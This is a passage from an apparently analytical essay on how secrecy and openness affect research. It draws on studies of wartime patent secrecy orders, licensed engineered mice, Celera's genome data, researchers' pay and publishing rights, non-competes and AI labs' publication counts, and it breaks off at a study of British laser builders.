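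A fall in patents may not mean a fall in inventions, because a firm that distrusts the patent office can keep its work as a trade secret instead. Gross thought a real fall in research was more likely. Earlier work suggests that large firms switch between patents and trade secrets most quickly, but here the small firms changed most.

Secrecy also appears to have delayed products. Gross collected 572 new chemical terms from the titles of wartime patents and searched for them in the catalogues of Du Pont, the largest American chemical manufacturer. About 10% of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in a given catalogue. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in 1944 or 1946, but the difference had disappeared by 1949. Customers may have lost less than this suggests, since other products could have served the same purposes.

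The effect on follow-on invention appeared only for patents from firms and inventors without wartime research contracts. Among these, secret patents filed in 1940 were 6.5 percentage points less likely ever to be cited than patents that officials had considered and cleared, while secret patents filed in 1945 were 6.4 points more likely. The 1945 result probably reflects the importance of the inventions that officials chose to keep secret, an advantage that long secrecy seems to have more than cancelled for the 1940 patents. The 12.9-point difference is fairly large, given that 86% of all patents in this comparison were cited at least once.

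Patents did not list their citations until 1947, so this measure misses the earliest follow-on work. Gross also counted how often later patent titles used new technical words. Words from secret patents filed in 1940 spread less than other new words, but those from secret patents filed in 1943 and 1944 did not show the same reduction.

The loss of follow-on work seems to have been temporary. The gap in citations came mainly from patents filed three or four years after the secret one and faded for later patents. Gross calls this a "missing generation" of inventions. Others eventually took up the ideas, but the work that would normally have come soon afterwards was never done.

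The orders kept technology out of view. Gross tracked more than a thousand new words from wartime patent titles in other patents and in books that Google has scanned. Before 1945, the use of words from secret patents grew no faster than the use of other new words, but it jumped in 1945 and stayed higher for at least ten years. The test can't detect spying or discussion of the same idea under another name, but it suggests that thousands of people in many firms kept quiet for years when the law required it.

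The findings about firms apply poorly to AI companies. A secrecy order took away the patent and often the chance to sell the invention, so firms lost most of the return on their research. A frontier lab chooses secrecy and still sells access to its models, so secrecy helps it earn that return. The findings about later inventions apply better, because an outsider who cannot learn of a method is in much the same position whoever hid it. The study found no effect for government contractors, which may also be relevant. They could get permission to disclose secret inventions to trusted suppliers, and this limited sharing may have kept follow-on work going. But contractors differed from other firms in many ways, so the study doesn't establish that sharing was the reason.

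### Access to engineered mice

Outsiders may know how a discovery works and still be unable to use it. Geneticists faced this problem in the 1990s with two kinds of engineered mice. Cre-lox mice let researchers switch off a gene in a chosen tissue, and Onco mice carry added genes that make them prone to cancer. The chemical company DuPont controlled the patents on both techniques. Its licence required scientists to report their progress every year, limited the informal exchange of mice, and gave DuPont a share of the revenue from any commercial application.

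The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, negotiated an end to most of these conditions for academics, in 1998 for Cre-lox mice and in 1999 for Onco mice. Scientists then needed only a one-page form and a small fee, according to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016).

In *Of Mice and Academics*, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2009) studied what happened next by linking 2,171 kinds of mice to the papers that first described them and counting each paper's citations up to 2006. Scientists who use a mouse normally cite its original paper, so the citations are a rough record of its use. The NIH agreements covered the mice in 130 of the papers. Most of the others described knock-out mice, which lack a particular gene. The University of Utah held the patent on the technique for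 making them but never enforced it, so access to these mice was easy throughout.

After the agreements, papers on Cre-lox and Onco mice received 30% more citations a year than expected from the comparison. The increase was 22% in the first three years after an initial adjustment period and 43% after that, which suggests a lasting change and not just a backlog of postponed projects.

Much of the growth came from newcomers. Citations by senior authors who had never cited a particular mouse paper rose by 38%, while those by senior authors who had already cited it rose by a statistically insignificant 13%. The research also spread to new subjects. The number of keywords that had never appeared in work citing a given mouse rose by 26%, while the number of keywords that had already appeared did not rise.

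The two agreements increased citations in different kinds of journals. Onco mice had been available from a non-profit laboratory since 1992, against DuPont's wishes, so the agreement mainly removed the legal risk and DuPont's claim on later products. Citations in applied journals rose by 57%, with no significant change in basic research journals. Cre-lox mice had been hard to get. Once they became available, citations in basic research journals more than doubled, while those in applied journals did not change.

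In the published version of the study, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016) reported that the agreements did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice. This finding is evidence against the fear that openness removes the incentive to invent, but only for academics, whose rewards come largely from grants and reputation. The study did not test whether a company like DuPont would pay for the next technique if it expected to lose control of that technique.

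The 30% figure may also overstate the growth in research as a whole. Some scientists who turned to Cre-lox mice would otherwise have used knock-out mice, and each switch raises citations to the Cre-lox papers while lowering citations to the knock-out papers. The separate estimates for Cre-lox mice are less secure than the overall result because they are based on only 28 papers.

The papers describing the mice were public all along, so the study measures the effect of access to a research tool, not of publication. Its closest parallel in AI is the release of a model's weights or code. Making a new kind of mouse from scratch took at least 18 months, and rebuilding a model from a paper also takes time, skill and money. The study gives reason to expect that released models will attract newcomers and unplanned uses, but it provides little evidence about the effect of publishing a paper alone.

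### Celera and the human genome

The race to sequence the human genome allowed a similar comparison. Laboratories in the public Human Genome Project agreed to release their data within 24 hours. The private company Celera published its own sequence in 2001 but restricted its use. Academics could use the data for free in non-commercial research, but companies needed a licence to develop products from it. The restriction on each gene ended when the public project also sequenced that gene, within about two years.

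Heidi Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, compared genes that Celera held with genes that the public project sequenced over the same period. The two groups looked similar beforehand, which makes it less likely that Celera ended up with the less interesting genes. Williams also followed individual genes before and after Celera's restrictions ended. Both methods suggested that the restrictions reduced later scientific research and product development by about 20% to 30%. The gap was still visible in 2009, several years after all the genes became public.

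This suggests that the effects of a short delay can outlast it, perhaps because researchers who start with one gene develop knowledge and tools that keep them working on it. A six-month embargo on an AI paper could have a similar effect if other teams commit to a different method in the meantime. But AI researchers can change methods more easily than biologists can change genes, and a clearly better method will probably attract them even if it arrives late. Celera's restrictions also limited the use of data that people could already see, whereas an embargo hides the method altogether.

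### Comparing the designs

The four studies treat different things as openness, which explains much of the apparent disagreement between them.

| Study | What became more open or more closed | Effect on later work | Effect on variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boudreau and Lakhani | Rivals' unfinished code | Openness reduced effort but raised the best scores | Openness narrowed the search |
| Gross | Knowledge of an invention, along with the right to patent it | Long secrecy reduced follow-on invention | Not tested |
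| Murray and colleagues | The supply of mice and the terms of use | Openness raised citations by 30% | Openness widened the range of people and subjects |
| Williams | The terms for using gene data | Restrictions cut research and products by 20–30% | Not tested |

In all three natural experiments, restrictions reduced follow-on work. But these studies follow discoveries that had already been made, so they can show how much others lost when access was restricted, but not whether the prospect of exclusive control had encouraged the discovery. The contest comes closer to measuring both effects, because the same people decided how hard to work and how much to borrow. It is also the only one of the four studies in which openness clearly reduced effort.

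Openness reduced the variety of approaches in the contest but increased it in the mouse study. Contestants all worked on one problem with one score, so a rival's good solution was a reason to abandon other approaches. Geneticists could choose their own questions, and cheap access to a mouse let them ask new ones. Openness in AI could therefore have either effect. Sharing the details of how to raise a particular benchmark score is likely to draw teams towards the same method, while sharing a general tool, such as a model that people can adapt to many purposes, is more likely to widen the range of research.

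The timing of disclosure may also matter. Participants in the contest saw unfinished work within moments, but the mouse papers described finished research. An AI lab that publishes completed projects gives its competitors time to follow their own ideas first, so it should cause less of the narrowing that Boudreau and Lakhani found.

A frontier lab that withholds a method hides knowledge from people who might have used it. Of the cases here, only the contest and the secrecy orders did the same. DuPont and Celera let others see the knowledge but restricted its use. A trade secret, unlike DuPont's patents, does not stop rivals from using a method they find independently, so the harm from a lab's secrecy should shrink as soon as others find the method.

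## Studies of pay, job moves and the right to publish

When a lab withholds a method, it also hides the work of the people who developed it, which can make it harder for them to find another job. Economists have measured how much pay researchers want in return for not publishing, but mainly among scientists outside AI. Recent reporting on AI companies gives some idea of how well those results apply to AI researchers.

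### Papers as a credential

An employer who wants to hire a researcher from another company cannot see most of that person's work there. A published paper shows some of it. The paper names its authors and describes work that outsiders can check, and its citations suggest whether other researchers found it useful. This evidence is imperfect because a long author list does not show who had the ideas, but an outside employer can read it without asking the researcher's current employer.

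Without papers, the new employer has to rely on interviews, references and the reputation of the candidate's company. Interviews work poorly when the candidate has signed a non-disclosure agreement, because the agreement may cover the details that would best show their skill. Interviews can also lead to lawsuits. According to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, Apple is suing OpenAI, which employs more than 400 former Apple staff, for allegedly using internal Apple code names to get confidential information out of prospective hires.

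### Several offers to one scientist

Stern (2004) studied how much pay scientists give up to work for employers that let them publish, in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* Comparing the pay of scientists who already have jobs would be misleading, because the best scientists can often get both higher pay and more freedom.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strong scientist can earn $150,000 in a job that forbids papers or $120,000 in one that allows them, and that a weaker scientist can earn $100,000 or $80,000. Each would have to give up 20% of the higher salary to publish. If the strong scientist takes the open job and the weaker one takes the closed job, they earn $120,000 and $100,000, so open jobs appear to pay more.

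Stern avoided this problem by comparing different offers to the same person. Williams (2015), in *Scientific workforce*, a set of lecture notes by the economist who studied Celera's gene data, describes the survey. Stern asked biologists who were finishing their first postdoctoral fellowship at a leading university or medical centre about their final job offers. In the main sample, 66 people had 164 offers between them. The analysis amounts to

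log(salary) = A + b × S + other features of the job

A is a separate constant for each scientist, which accounts for ability and anything else that is the same across that person's offers. S is 1 if the job allows publication and 0 if not, and b measures the difference in pay.

Stern estimated b at −0.19. Converted from logarithms, this is a discount of about 17% for jobs that allowed papers, or equivalently a premium of about 21% for jobs that forbade them. Williams rounds the discount to 20%. When Stern left out the constants, and so compared offers made to different people, b was slightly positive and statistically insignificant.

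The result was similar when Stern excluded the academic jobs, so it doesn't simply reflect the lower pay at universities. In case firms had made some offers half-heartedly, Stern also compared accepted offers with rejected ones and found the two groups much alike.

The 17% may understate how much scientists value openness, because a firm that benefits from its scientists' papers may pass on some of the gain in higher salaries. In that case

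measured discount = value to the scientist − gain passed on in pay

However, the pay discount may reflect more than the right to publish. Williams notes that the measures of openness in Stern's survey tended to go together, so an employer that allowed papers was also more likely to let scientists continue their postdoctoral projects. Some may have accepted lower pay mainly to continue those projects. Stern's design also cannot distinguish scientists who enjoy taking part in science from those who want a public record for their next job search.

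### How much individual researchers care

Other surveys found that scientists differ widely in how much they value publishing. Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, used data on more than 1,900 science and engineering doctoral candidates who were about to look for work. Over a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would give up publishing without extra pay, though some candidates would not give it up for virtually any amount of money.

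Sauermann and Roach used a different method from Stern's. In an earlier version of *The Price of Silence*, based on 1,400 junior life scientists, they asked for the lowest salary each person would accept in industrial research jobs that differed only in opportunities to publish. The difference between a person's answers is the price that person puts on publishing, whereas Stern's estimate is an average. But the survey choices were hypothetical, while the salaries in Stern's data came from real offers.

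Whether a secretive firm has to pay more may depend on whether it needs to hire people who care about publishing, which would help reconcile the two results. Suppose ten equally good candidates apply and four of them don't care about publishing. A firm with four vacancies can fill them without paying extra. A firm with eight vacancies must also hire four people who do care, and it may have to raise the salary for everyone. Stern's biologists had stayed in academic research after their doctorates, so they probably included fewer people indifferent to publishing. Roach and Sauermann (2010) found in *A taste for science?* that doctoral students who prefer industry have a weaker "taste for science" and care more about salary.

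A secretive firm could therefore avoid paying much extra by hiring people who don't mind secrecy. But candidates who rated their own ability highly, or who had trained at top institutions, put a higher price on publishing. In the working paper *Not All Scientists pay to be Scientists*, Sauermann and Roach (2011) concluded that these people are no cheaper to hire than other scientists if a firm lets them publish, but cost more if it doesn't. Frontier labs compete for this group, so they probably can't rely on finding enough candidates who don't mind secrecy.

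*The Price of Silence* also found that life scientists who valued papers mainly for helping them get jobs asked for less extra pay to give up publishing than those who wanted to advance knowledge. Sauermann and Roach suggest that money is a closer substitute for a credential than for a contribution to science. A lab that pays very well can compensate a researcher for a weaker CV, but it may still lose someone who wants other people to use the work.

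### Restrictions on changing jobs

A non-compete agreement can prevent a researcher from using a strong public record to get a job at a competitor. In such an agreement, an employee promises not to work for a competitor for some time after leaving. Firms use these agreements partly to protect secrets. Marx and Fleming explain in *Non-compete Agreements* that it is hard to tell whether a former employee is keeping a non-disclosure agreement but easy to find out where that person works.

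Michigan provided a natural experiment on how much non-compete agreements limit job moves. The state had banned them since 1905, but in March 1985 its legislature repealed the ban, apparently by accident, as part of a general reform of antitrust law. In *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment*, Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2009) compared inventors in Michigan with inventors in states that still did not enforce non-competes. In a version circulated a year earlier, they followed 98,468 inventors through their patents and recorded a move when an inventor's next patent belonged to a different employer.

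Marx and Fleming report that job changes among Michigan inventors fell by 8.1% relative to the other states, and that inventors with highly specialised skills were twice as likely to stay with their employers. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because the earlier version put the fall at 19.8% for inventors outside the car industry. The method also misses any job in which a person filed no patent. Still, the result for specialists is relevant to AI, since someone who knows how to train very large language models has few possible employers that do not compete with their current one.

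Marx (2011), in *The Firm Strikes Back*, surveyed 1,029 engineers and interviewed 52 people who had worked on speech recognition, a branch of AI, to find out what happened to those who left their jobs. MIT News reports that about a third of those who had signed a non-compete changed industry in their next job. Many took pay cuts and stopped using skills they had spent years acquiring. About 70% of signers learned of the agreement only after accepting the job, by which time they had presumably turned down their other offers.

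The interviewees who took such detours left their field because they feared a lawsuit, though none had faced one. Some also avoided former colleagues so that their old employer would not find out where they worked, and one company left new recruits out of its telephone directory for the same reason. Non-competes can therefore weaken the personal contacts that researchers need when they have no papers to show.

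Non-compete agreements can also lower pay. *Locked in*, from University of Michigan News, reports an estimate that technology workers in a state such as California, which does not enforce non-competes, would earn 2.5% to 3.5% less if the state enforced them as strictly as Florida does. California law protects OpenAI and Anthropic employees in San Francisco, but many of Google DeepMind's staff work in London.

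In 2025 former DeepMind employees described non-competes that made some staff wait months before joining a rival, especially those working on important projects such as the Gemini models. Some senior researchers had to spend a full year on paid leave before they could start another job, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules*. One former employee called a year "forever in AI" and asked who would want to hire someone who couldn't start until then.

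Because their leave is paid, these researchers avoid the loss of income that many engineers in Marx's research suffered. They still lose time in a field where methods change within months, and those whose latest papers are under embargo may have no recent public work to show during much of their leave.

### From universities to AI companies

Companies appear to rely heavily on papers when they recruit from universities. Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2025), in *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, found that young, highly cited scholars at leading institutions were the most likely to move to industry. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, in *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* (Schneier on Security, 2026), give an estimate from a model based on nearly seven million papers. Researchers about five years into their careers whose work was among the most cited were 100 times more likely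 to move in the following year than ten-year veterans with average citations.

The figure compares two very different groups, so it is weak evidence about a typical researcher. It also doesn't prove that firms hire people because of their citations, since talented people would attract both citations and job offers. But it fits the idea that a public record helps employers notice young researchers.

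After the researchers moved to companies, their work tended to become less novel and have less impact. The companies may direct people towards less original projects. They may also keep the best work secret, which would make the published record worse even if the research were just as good. Some decline would be likely anyway, because firms recruit people whose recent papers have done unusually well, and few researchers keep that up. Citation data alone cannot separate these explanations, but all three would weaken a researcher's public record.

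### Whether high pay has made publishing matter less

AI companies now pay some researchers far more than the biologists in Stern's study could have expected. Schneier and Sanders cite a report that Meta offered one researcher $250 million over four years. A 17% discount on that offer would be about $11 million a year, and few researchers would probably give up that much for permission to publish.

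Reports on the 2026 job market give some support to the claim that pay now matters more to researchers than publishing. Axios's list of what researchers want includes money, shares in companies that may soon go public, computing power, influence over products and freedom to choose a technical approach, but not publishing. Some researchers also want to earn as much as they can before AI automates more of their work, and a credential is less useful to someone who expects to have only a few more years of bargaining power.

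Google DeepMind may be the best test so far, as it tightened its publication rules while its competitors were recruiting heavily. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports on the firm Zeki Data's analysis of 20,900 research and engineering staff at ten companies. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 people for each one who left, but by the third quarter of 2026 the ratio had fallen to about two to one. Zeki's researchers said the tighter rules may have weakened one of the lab's main attractions.

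The timing is weak evidence for this, because a lot else changed between 2023 and 2026. Google reorganised the lab around its Gemini products, and rivals offered more money. The five current and former employees who spoke to Nolan about the departures mentioned cash offers, low morale, frustration with Google's position in the AI race and the appeal of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic. Differences between companies are also hard to interpret. Anthropic hired 22 people for each one who left in 2025, but a young, very fast-growing company will have a high ratio whatever its publication rules.

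Of the people who left DeepMind in the year before Zeki's analysis, 25% went to Anthropic and 14% to OpenAI. Both companies withhold important methods, so these researchers probably did not leave mainly to publish more.

But this doesn't show that they no longer cared about publishing. If all the labs with the most money and computing power restrict papers, a researcher who wants to work at one of them has to accept the restrictions. The choice between two such labs reveals almost nothing about how much that person values publishing. Higher pay could even make researchers seek more openness, because people who already have enough money can better afford to give some up for it.

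Repeating Stern's study with AI researchers who hold several offers could settle the question. The data would need to include salary, shares, computing power and the exact publication rules for each job, and some offers would have to come from universities or companies that publish freely. If researchers with very high offers gave up a much smaller percentage of their pay to publish than others did, that would support the claim. If the percentage stayed near 17%, the claim would be wrong.

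A second approach would use DeepMind's embargo on strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. If the embargo drove people away, departures should have risen more among researchers whose papers it covered than among the rest. Zeki's figures provide slight evidence of this. Specialists in language models and systems that handle several kinds of data made up 19.2% of those who left in the past year and 15.6% of those who joined, while the lab grew stronger in robotics and machine learning for science. But rivals were also bidding hardest for language-model specialists, so a proper test would compare people with similar outside offers.

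Researchers have begun to collect some of the necessary records. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Attention and Money Is All You Need* describes a study that links new data on individuals to their academic publications to measure the pay gap between universities and industry and how a move changes what researchers produce. Adding each employer's publication rules to such data would bring researchers much closer to answering the question.

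### Senior researchers and newcomers

The effect of secrecy on a researcher's career probably depends most on whether they were already well known. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the 2017 transformer paper, left Google for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, left Google for Anthropic. Both made their names with work that Google published. Neither needs another paper to get hired, and a year without publishing would do little harm to either reputation.

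Papers also identify less famous members of a team. Zeki could report that 13 of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 named authors had left DeepMind because the paper listed them. If a company releases a product without naming the people who built it, recruiters have no such list, and a junior engineer who solved an important problem may be unknown outside the company.

A researcher who joins a closed lab straight from a doctorate starts with a few student papers, which soon become dated. Someone hired without a research degree may have none. Recommendations from former colleagues probably still work fairly well among frontier labs, which recruit from the same small pool. They help less when someone wants to return to a university, where hiring committees expect publications.

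Secrecy could save a company money on junior staff. If rivals cannot tell which junior researchers are exceptional, they are less likely to make the large offers that force the company to raise pay. Sauermann and Roach describe the reverse case, in which scientists accept lower pay now so they can publish, then use the papers to demand more or leave. By this reasoning, a ban on papers would raise the pay a firm has to offer new recruits but slow their later raises. None of these studies tested that prediction. A future study could compare the raises and outside offers of junior researchers who had similar records when they joined but went to teams with different publication rules.

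Very large pay packages may therefore make the right to publish less valuable to senior researchers and more valuable to newcomers. A senior researcher who already has such an offer gains little from another paper, while a widely read paper may be a newcomer's best chance of ever getting one of these offers.

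## Counts of papers and co-authorship by AI companies

If AI companies now let their staff publish less, they should be producing fewer papers, or at least a smaller share of the field's papers. Their share of papers at leading AI conferences has fallen since about 2020, but it is much less certain that the number of their papers has fallen too.

### Papers from AI startups

In July 2026, John Ioannidis and several co-authors posted a preprint on bioRxiv about 317 AI startups, each valued at more than $1 billion. They found 2,077 papers led by company staff, an average of between six and seven per company. More than half of the companies had none, and OpenAI received nearly 40% of the citations.

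These are totals to date, so they cannot show whether companies now publish less than they once did. A company with no papers may never have published any. Commenters discussing the study on the technology forum Hacker News pointed out that many startups build products on other companies' models and have little research to report.

The preprint also leaves out Google and Meta, which are not startups. Leaving out Google matters most. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) credits Google with 969 papers on generative AI between January 2020 and March 2025, compared with 64 for OpenAI and 62 for Anthropic. It divides the credit for each paper among institutions in proportion to their share of its authors.

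OpenAI's large share of citations is weak evidence of how open it is now, because older papers have had more time to collect citations. A company could stop publishing today and stay near the top of a citation ranking for years. One OpenAI paper from 2022, on training models to follow instructions, had about 13,000 citations by 2025, more than the 8,127 that Strauss and colleagues counted for all of Anthropic's work.

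### The share of conference papers with company authors

Yearly counts are better evidence of a trend. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman et al., 2026) used a language model to classify all 56,800 main papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024 by whether any author worked for a company and whether the paper offered code, used public data and described its experiments. The researchers checked 160 papers by hand and found the model's labels correct for company authorship in 96% of them and for code in 93%.

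The share of papers with a company author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then fell, though it was still higher in 2024 than in 2014. These figures are percentages, although Coakley and colleagues sometimes describe the fall as one in the number of industry papers. The conferences published 6,616 papers in 2021 and 12,026 in 2024, so the number of industry papers could have risen even as their share fell.

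If 30% of the 2021 papers had a company author, an invented figure used here for illustration, that would be about 1,985 papers. The number of company papers would then have fallen by 2024 only if their share had dropped below 16.5%. Companies may therefore have published as much as before, or more, while university output grew faster.

### Why more papers share code and data

Over the same period, company participation fell, but the share of papers that offered code and used public data rose from 11% to 64%. That share includes papers written entirely at universities, so it could have risen even if companies had shared nothing.

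Companies' papers did improve, however. Coakley and colleagues compared company and university papers on seven items, including code, data and computer hardware. University papers usually did better until 2017, and company papers did better more often from 2018. But in 2024 university papers were more likely to offer code at all five conferences, though less likely to explain how the authors had divided their data between training and testing.

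Coakley and colleagues suggest that companies now hold back commercially valuable work, so the papers they still publish are essentially academic research. This would raise the rate of code sharing, as in a hypothetical company with 100 finished projects, 40 of them commercially sensitive. If it published everything, it would release code for 4 of the sensitive projects and 42 of the others, or 46% of its papers. If it stopped publishing the sensitive projects, it would release code for 42 of its 60 papers, or 70%, and so look more open despite releasing less.

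This explanation is plausible, but the timing suggests it is incomplete. Company papers began to pull ahead in 2018, before the withdrawal, when companies' share of papers was near its peak. Conference rules do not explain the improvement well either. Four of the five conferences introduced checklists asking authors about code, data and similar details, the first in 2019, but sharing was already rising by then. Coakley and colleagues examined 35 trends, and only 15 became steeper after a checklist or similar guideline was introduced, about as many as expected by chance. A general change in what researchers expect of one another probably played a large part.

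The measures of sharing are also lenient. A paper counts as offering code if it contains a link, even if the link is broken or the code is incomplete. It counts as using open data if it relies on a well-known public dataset. ServiceNow, for example, replaces its own datasets with public ones when it publishes, so its papers would meet the test for open data even though the company keeps its own data secret.

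### The drop between 2023 and 2024

Strauss and colleagues counted papers instead of shares. They searched the research database OpenAlex for generative AI papers from five companies and six American universities, and added papers and research posts from the websites of Anthropic and OpenAI. Google DeepMind's output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024. The drop was larger than at any other institution except possibly Meta, whose figures the researchers set aside.

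That is weaker evidence of a retreat than it appears, because Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington also published noticeably fewer papers. Universities don't have corporate publication review, so commercial secrecy cannot easily explain their decline. Oddly, their output fell in a year when the five conferences in Coakley's study published 36% more papers. The database may have been slow to add recent work, or authors may have used the search terms less often. Google DeepMind's output fell further than the universities' did, and that difference is better evidence of a retreat.

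Even that extra drop has more than one possible cause. Strauss and colleagues mention reports that DeepMind was withholding papers for competitive reasons, and its change from a pure research lab to the developer of the Gemini models. Researchers who move to a product team may write fewer papers even if nobody stops them from publishing. DeepMind's six-month embargo on certain papers could also have contributed, if it was in force by 2024. A new embargo delays some papers until the following year, which lowers the count in the first year only, even if every paper eventually appears.

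### Company funding and joint papers

Funding is another measure of companies' involvement in research. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues (2025) examined about 49,800 papers from ten conferences and identified funders from the acknowledgements. The share of papers with company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022.

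The number of these papers may hardly have changed. The conferences in Coakley's study grew by 18% between 2020 and 2022, and similar growth at the ten conferences would have roughly offset the fall in share. Acknowledgements are also an incomplete record, because authors sometimes forget to name a funder and a company's employees may see no reason to name their employer as one. The measure therefore probably captures support for outside researchers better than it captures companies' own research.

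Papers that companies and universities write together followed a similar trend. In *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, Yamauchi and Katsurai (2024) took authors' affiliations directly from 20,549 papers at the AAAI and IJCAI conferences between 2010 and 2023 and identified 1,919 joint papers. The share of joint papers was flat until 2017, peaked around 2020 or 2021 and then declined.

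| Study | What it measures | Change over time |
|---|---|---|
| Coakley and colleagues | Share of papers with a company author | Peaked in 2018–2021, then fell |
| Gnewuch and colleagues | Share of papers that acknowledge company funding | 11% in 2020, 9% in 2022 |
| Yamauchi and Katsurai | Share of papers written jointly by companies and universities | Peaked around 2020–2021, then fell |
| Strauss and colleagues | Number of generative AI papers from each institution | Fell at many institutions between 2023 and 2024, steeply at Google DeepMind |

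The three studies of companies' share of papers agree closely, but their data overlap because all three include AAAI and IJCAI. In all three, the share peaked before ChatGPT launched in November 2022. If secrecy caused the decline, the secrecy began before the frontier labs visibly stopped describing their methods. The growth of university research explains the first year or two of the decline at least as well.

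Not every company published fewer joint papers. Alibaba's fell from 137 in 2021 to 61 in 2023, while those of Microsoft Research Asia, based in Beijing, rose from 79 to 101. These two organisations dominate the data, with more than 500 joint papers each over the whole period, compared with 57 for Google. OpenAI and Anthropic are not among the ten most active companies, so the study gives little direct evidence about collaboration with frontier labs. Strauss and colleagues, whose sample includes those labs, found surprisingly little co-authorship between the five companies and six universities they studied.

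Since 2012, university authors have been listed first on about 80% of the joint papers that Yamauchi and Katsurai found. The first author of an AI paper usually does most of the writing, so a count of papers led by company staff, like the one by Ioannidis and co-authors, probably misses most joint papers.

The joint papers also resemble ordinary academic research. Yamauchi and Katsurai trained a language model to tell the abstracts of joint papers from those of papers without company authors. It was right only 61% of the time on a balanced set, where guessing would give 50%. This fits the suggestion that companies publish their research that is closest to academic work. But the test used only abstracts, and companies and universities may collaborate on sensitive projects that never produce a paper.

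### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on how much they reveal about the models they sell, which paper counts do not show. A company gets a point for each of the 100 indicators that its disclosures about one flagship model satisfy. In the latest edition, from December 2025, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

Six companies have appeared in every edition:

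| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |

All six scored higher in 2024 than in 2023 and lower in 2025 than in 2024, probably in large part because the scoring changed. The first edition relied on information the index team could find in public. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* kept the same indicators but let companies submit reports containing information they had not published before. The team then made several indicators stricter for 2025, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the official page of Stanford CRFM, which runs the index.

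Rankings within a single year are safer to compare, because every company is scored on the same indicators. Of the six companies, Meta ranked first and OpenAI second in 2023, but by 2025 Meta was last and OpenAI second to last. AI21 Labs rose from fifth to first. The new indicators may have suited some companies better than others, but such a large reversal suggests that Meta and OpenAI became less transparent relative to the rest.

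Companies also differ in how much they help with the scoring. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists seven companies, including Google, OpenAI and Meta, that submitted reports on their own models. The index team prepared the reports for the other six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI. A company that does not take part may lose points for information the team failed to find.

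The index covers much more than research. One of the original indicators, for example, was whether a developer disclosed the wages of the people who labelled its data. A company can gain points for that while keeping its training methods secret, so a higher score does not necessarily mean that other researchers can learn more from the company. Amazon's rise from 12 to 39 is not evidence that it publishes more papers.

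### What the counts miss

Research databases cover company publications unevenly. OpenAlex contained no papers from Anthropic, so Strauss and colleagues collected them from the company's website. They also found that their data lacked the final version of OpenAI's paper on following instructions. Its 13,000 citations would have raised OpenAI's total of 17,709 by nearly three-quarters.

Researchers must also decide what counts as a paper. Strauss and colleagues included research posts on the Anthropic and OpenAI websites but left out system cards, company documents that describe a new model's abilities, risks and test results. Some system cards contain substantial research, while some posts are short summaries. A company that moves its findings from papers to system cards would seem more secretive in this count than it is.

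Gnewuch and colleagues suspect that the decline in conference papers is partly due to companies publishing elsewhere. They give the example of Meta, which released the technical report on its LLaMA model on arXiv rather than at a conference. Outsiders can read such a report as easily as a conference paper, but no independent reviewers have checked it, so moving from conferences to preprints reduces scrutiny more than it reduces the transfer of knowledge.

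Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), a review of 13 organisations, warns that developers increasingly share information in private and that recent laws and voluntary commitments encourage this. Private disclosure may help regulators, but it doesn't help researchers who want to build on the work.

A more serious problem is that papers vary widely in importance. The company-funded papers in Gnewuch's data from 2018 to 2022 had a median of 86 citations but a mean of 304, because a few were cited very often. A lab could publish 99 minor papers and withhold one as useful as the transformer paper, and its count would fall by only 1%. Citation counts can't correct for this, because unreleased papers receive no citations.

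Counts by company also do not show which team wrote a paper. Coakley and colleagues classed a paper as industry work if at least one author had a company affiliation, so a paper from a student's summer project at Google counts as much as one by the engineers who train Gemini. A large company can keep up its total with work on robotics or medicine while its language-model team publishes nothing.

Following individual people would be more informative. Researchers could identify the lab staff who published on training language models between 2020 and 2022, then count what those still at the same lab have published on the subject since. University staff who worked on the same topics would provide a comparison. A much steeper fall in publications among the lab's staff would be stronger evidence of a retreat from publishing than any existing count, although it would not show how valuable the missing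 papers were.

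## Attempts to rebuild results from published papers

Trying to rebuild a result from the paper that reports it is a more direct test of how much another team can do with the paper than counting publications. The best-known early evidence comes from a sociologist's study of physicists in the 1970s, and computer scientists have since tried to rebuild results from hundreds of AI papers.

### The laser builders

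In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) studied how British laboratories learned to build the TEA laser, a gas laser announced by a Canadian defence laboratory in 1970. It worked at atmospheric pressure, about twice the pressure anyone else had managed. The laser was small and fairly cheap, and someone who had built the simpler version once could build another in a few days.

Collins asked at each laboratory who else was working on the laser, and by the summer of 1971 he had found seven in Britain that had built one or were trying to. A questionnaire to every physics department in the country, a check of grant applications and a search of citations turned up no others. He interviewed people at all seven and later at the five North American laboratories that had passed the technique to Britain. The laser suited the study because success was easy to judge by whether it produced a beam.

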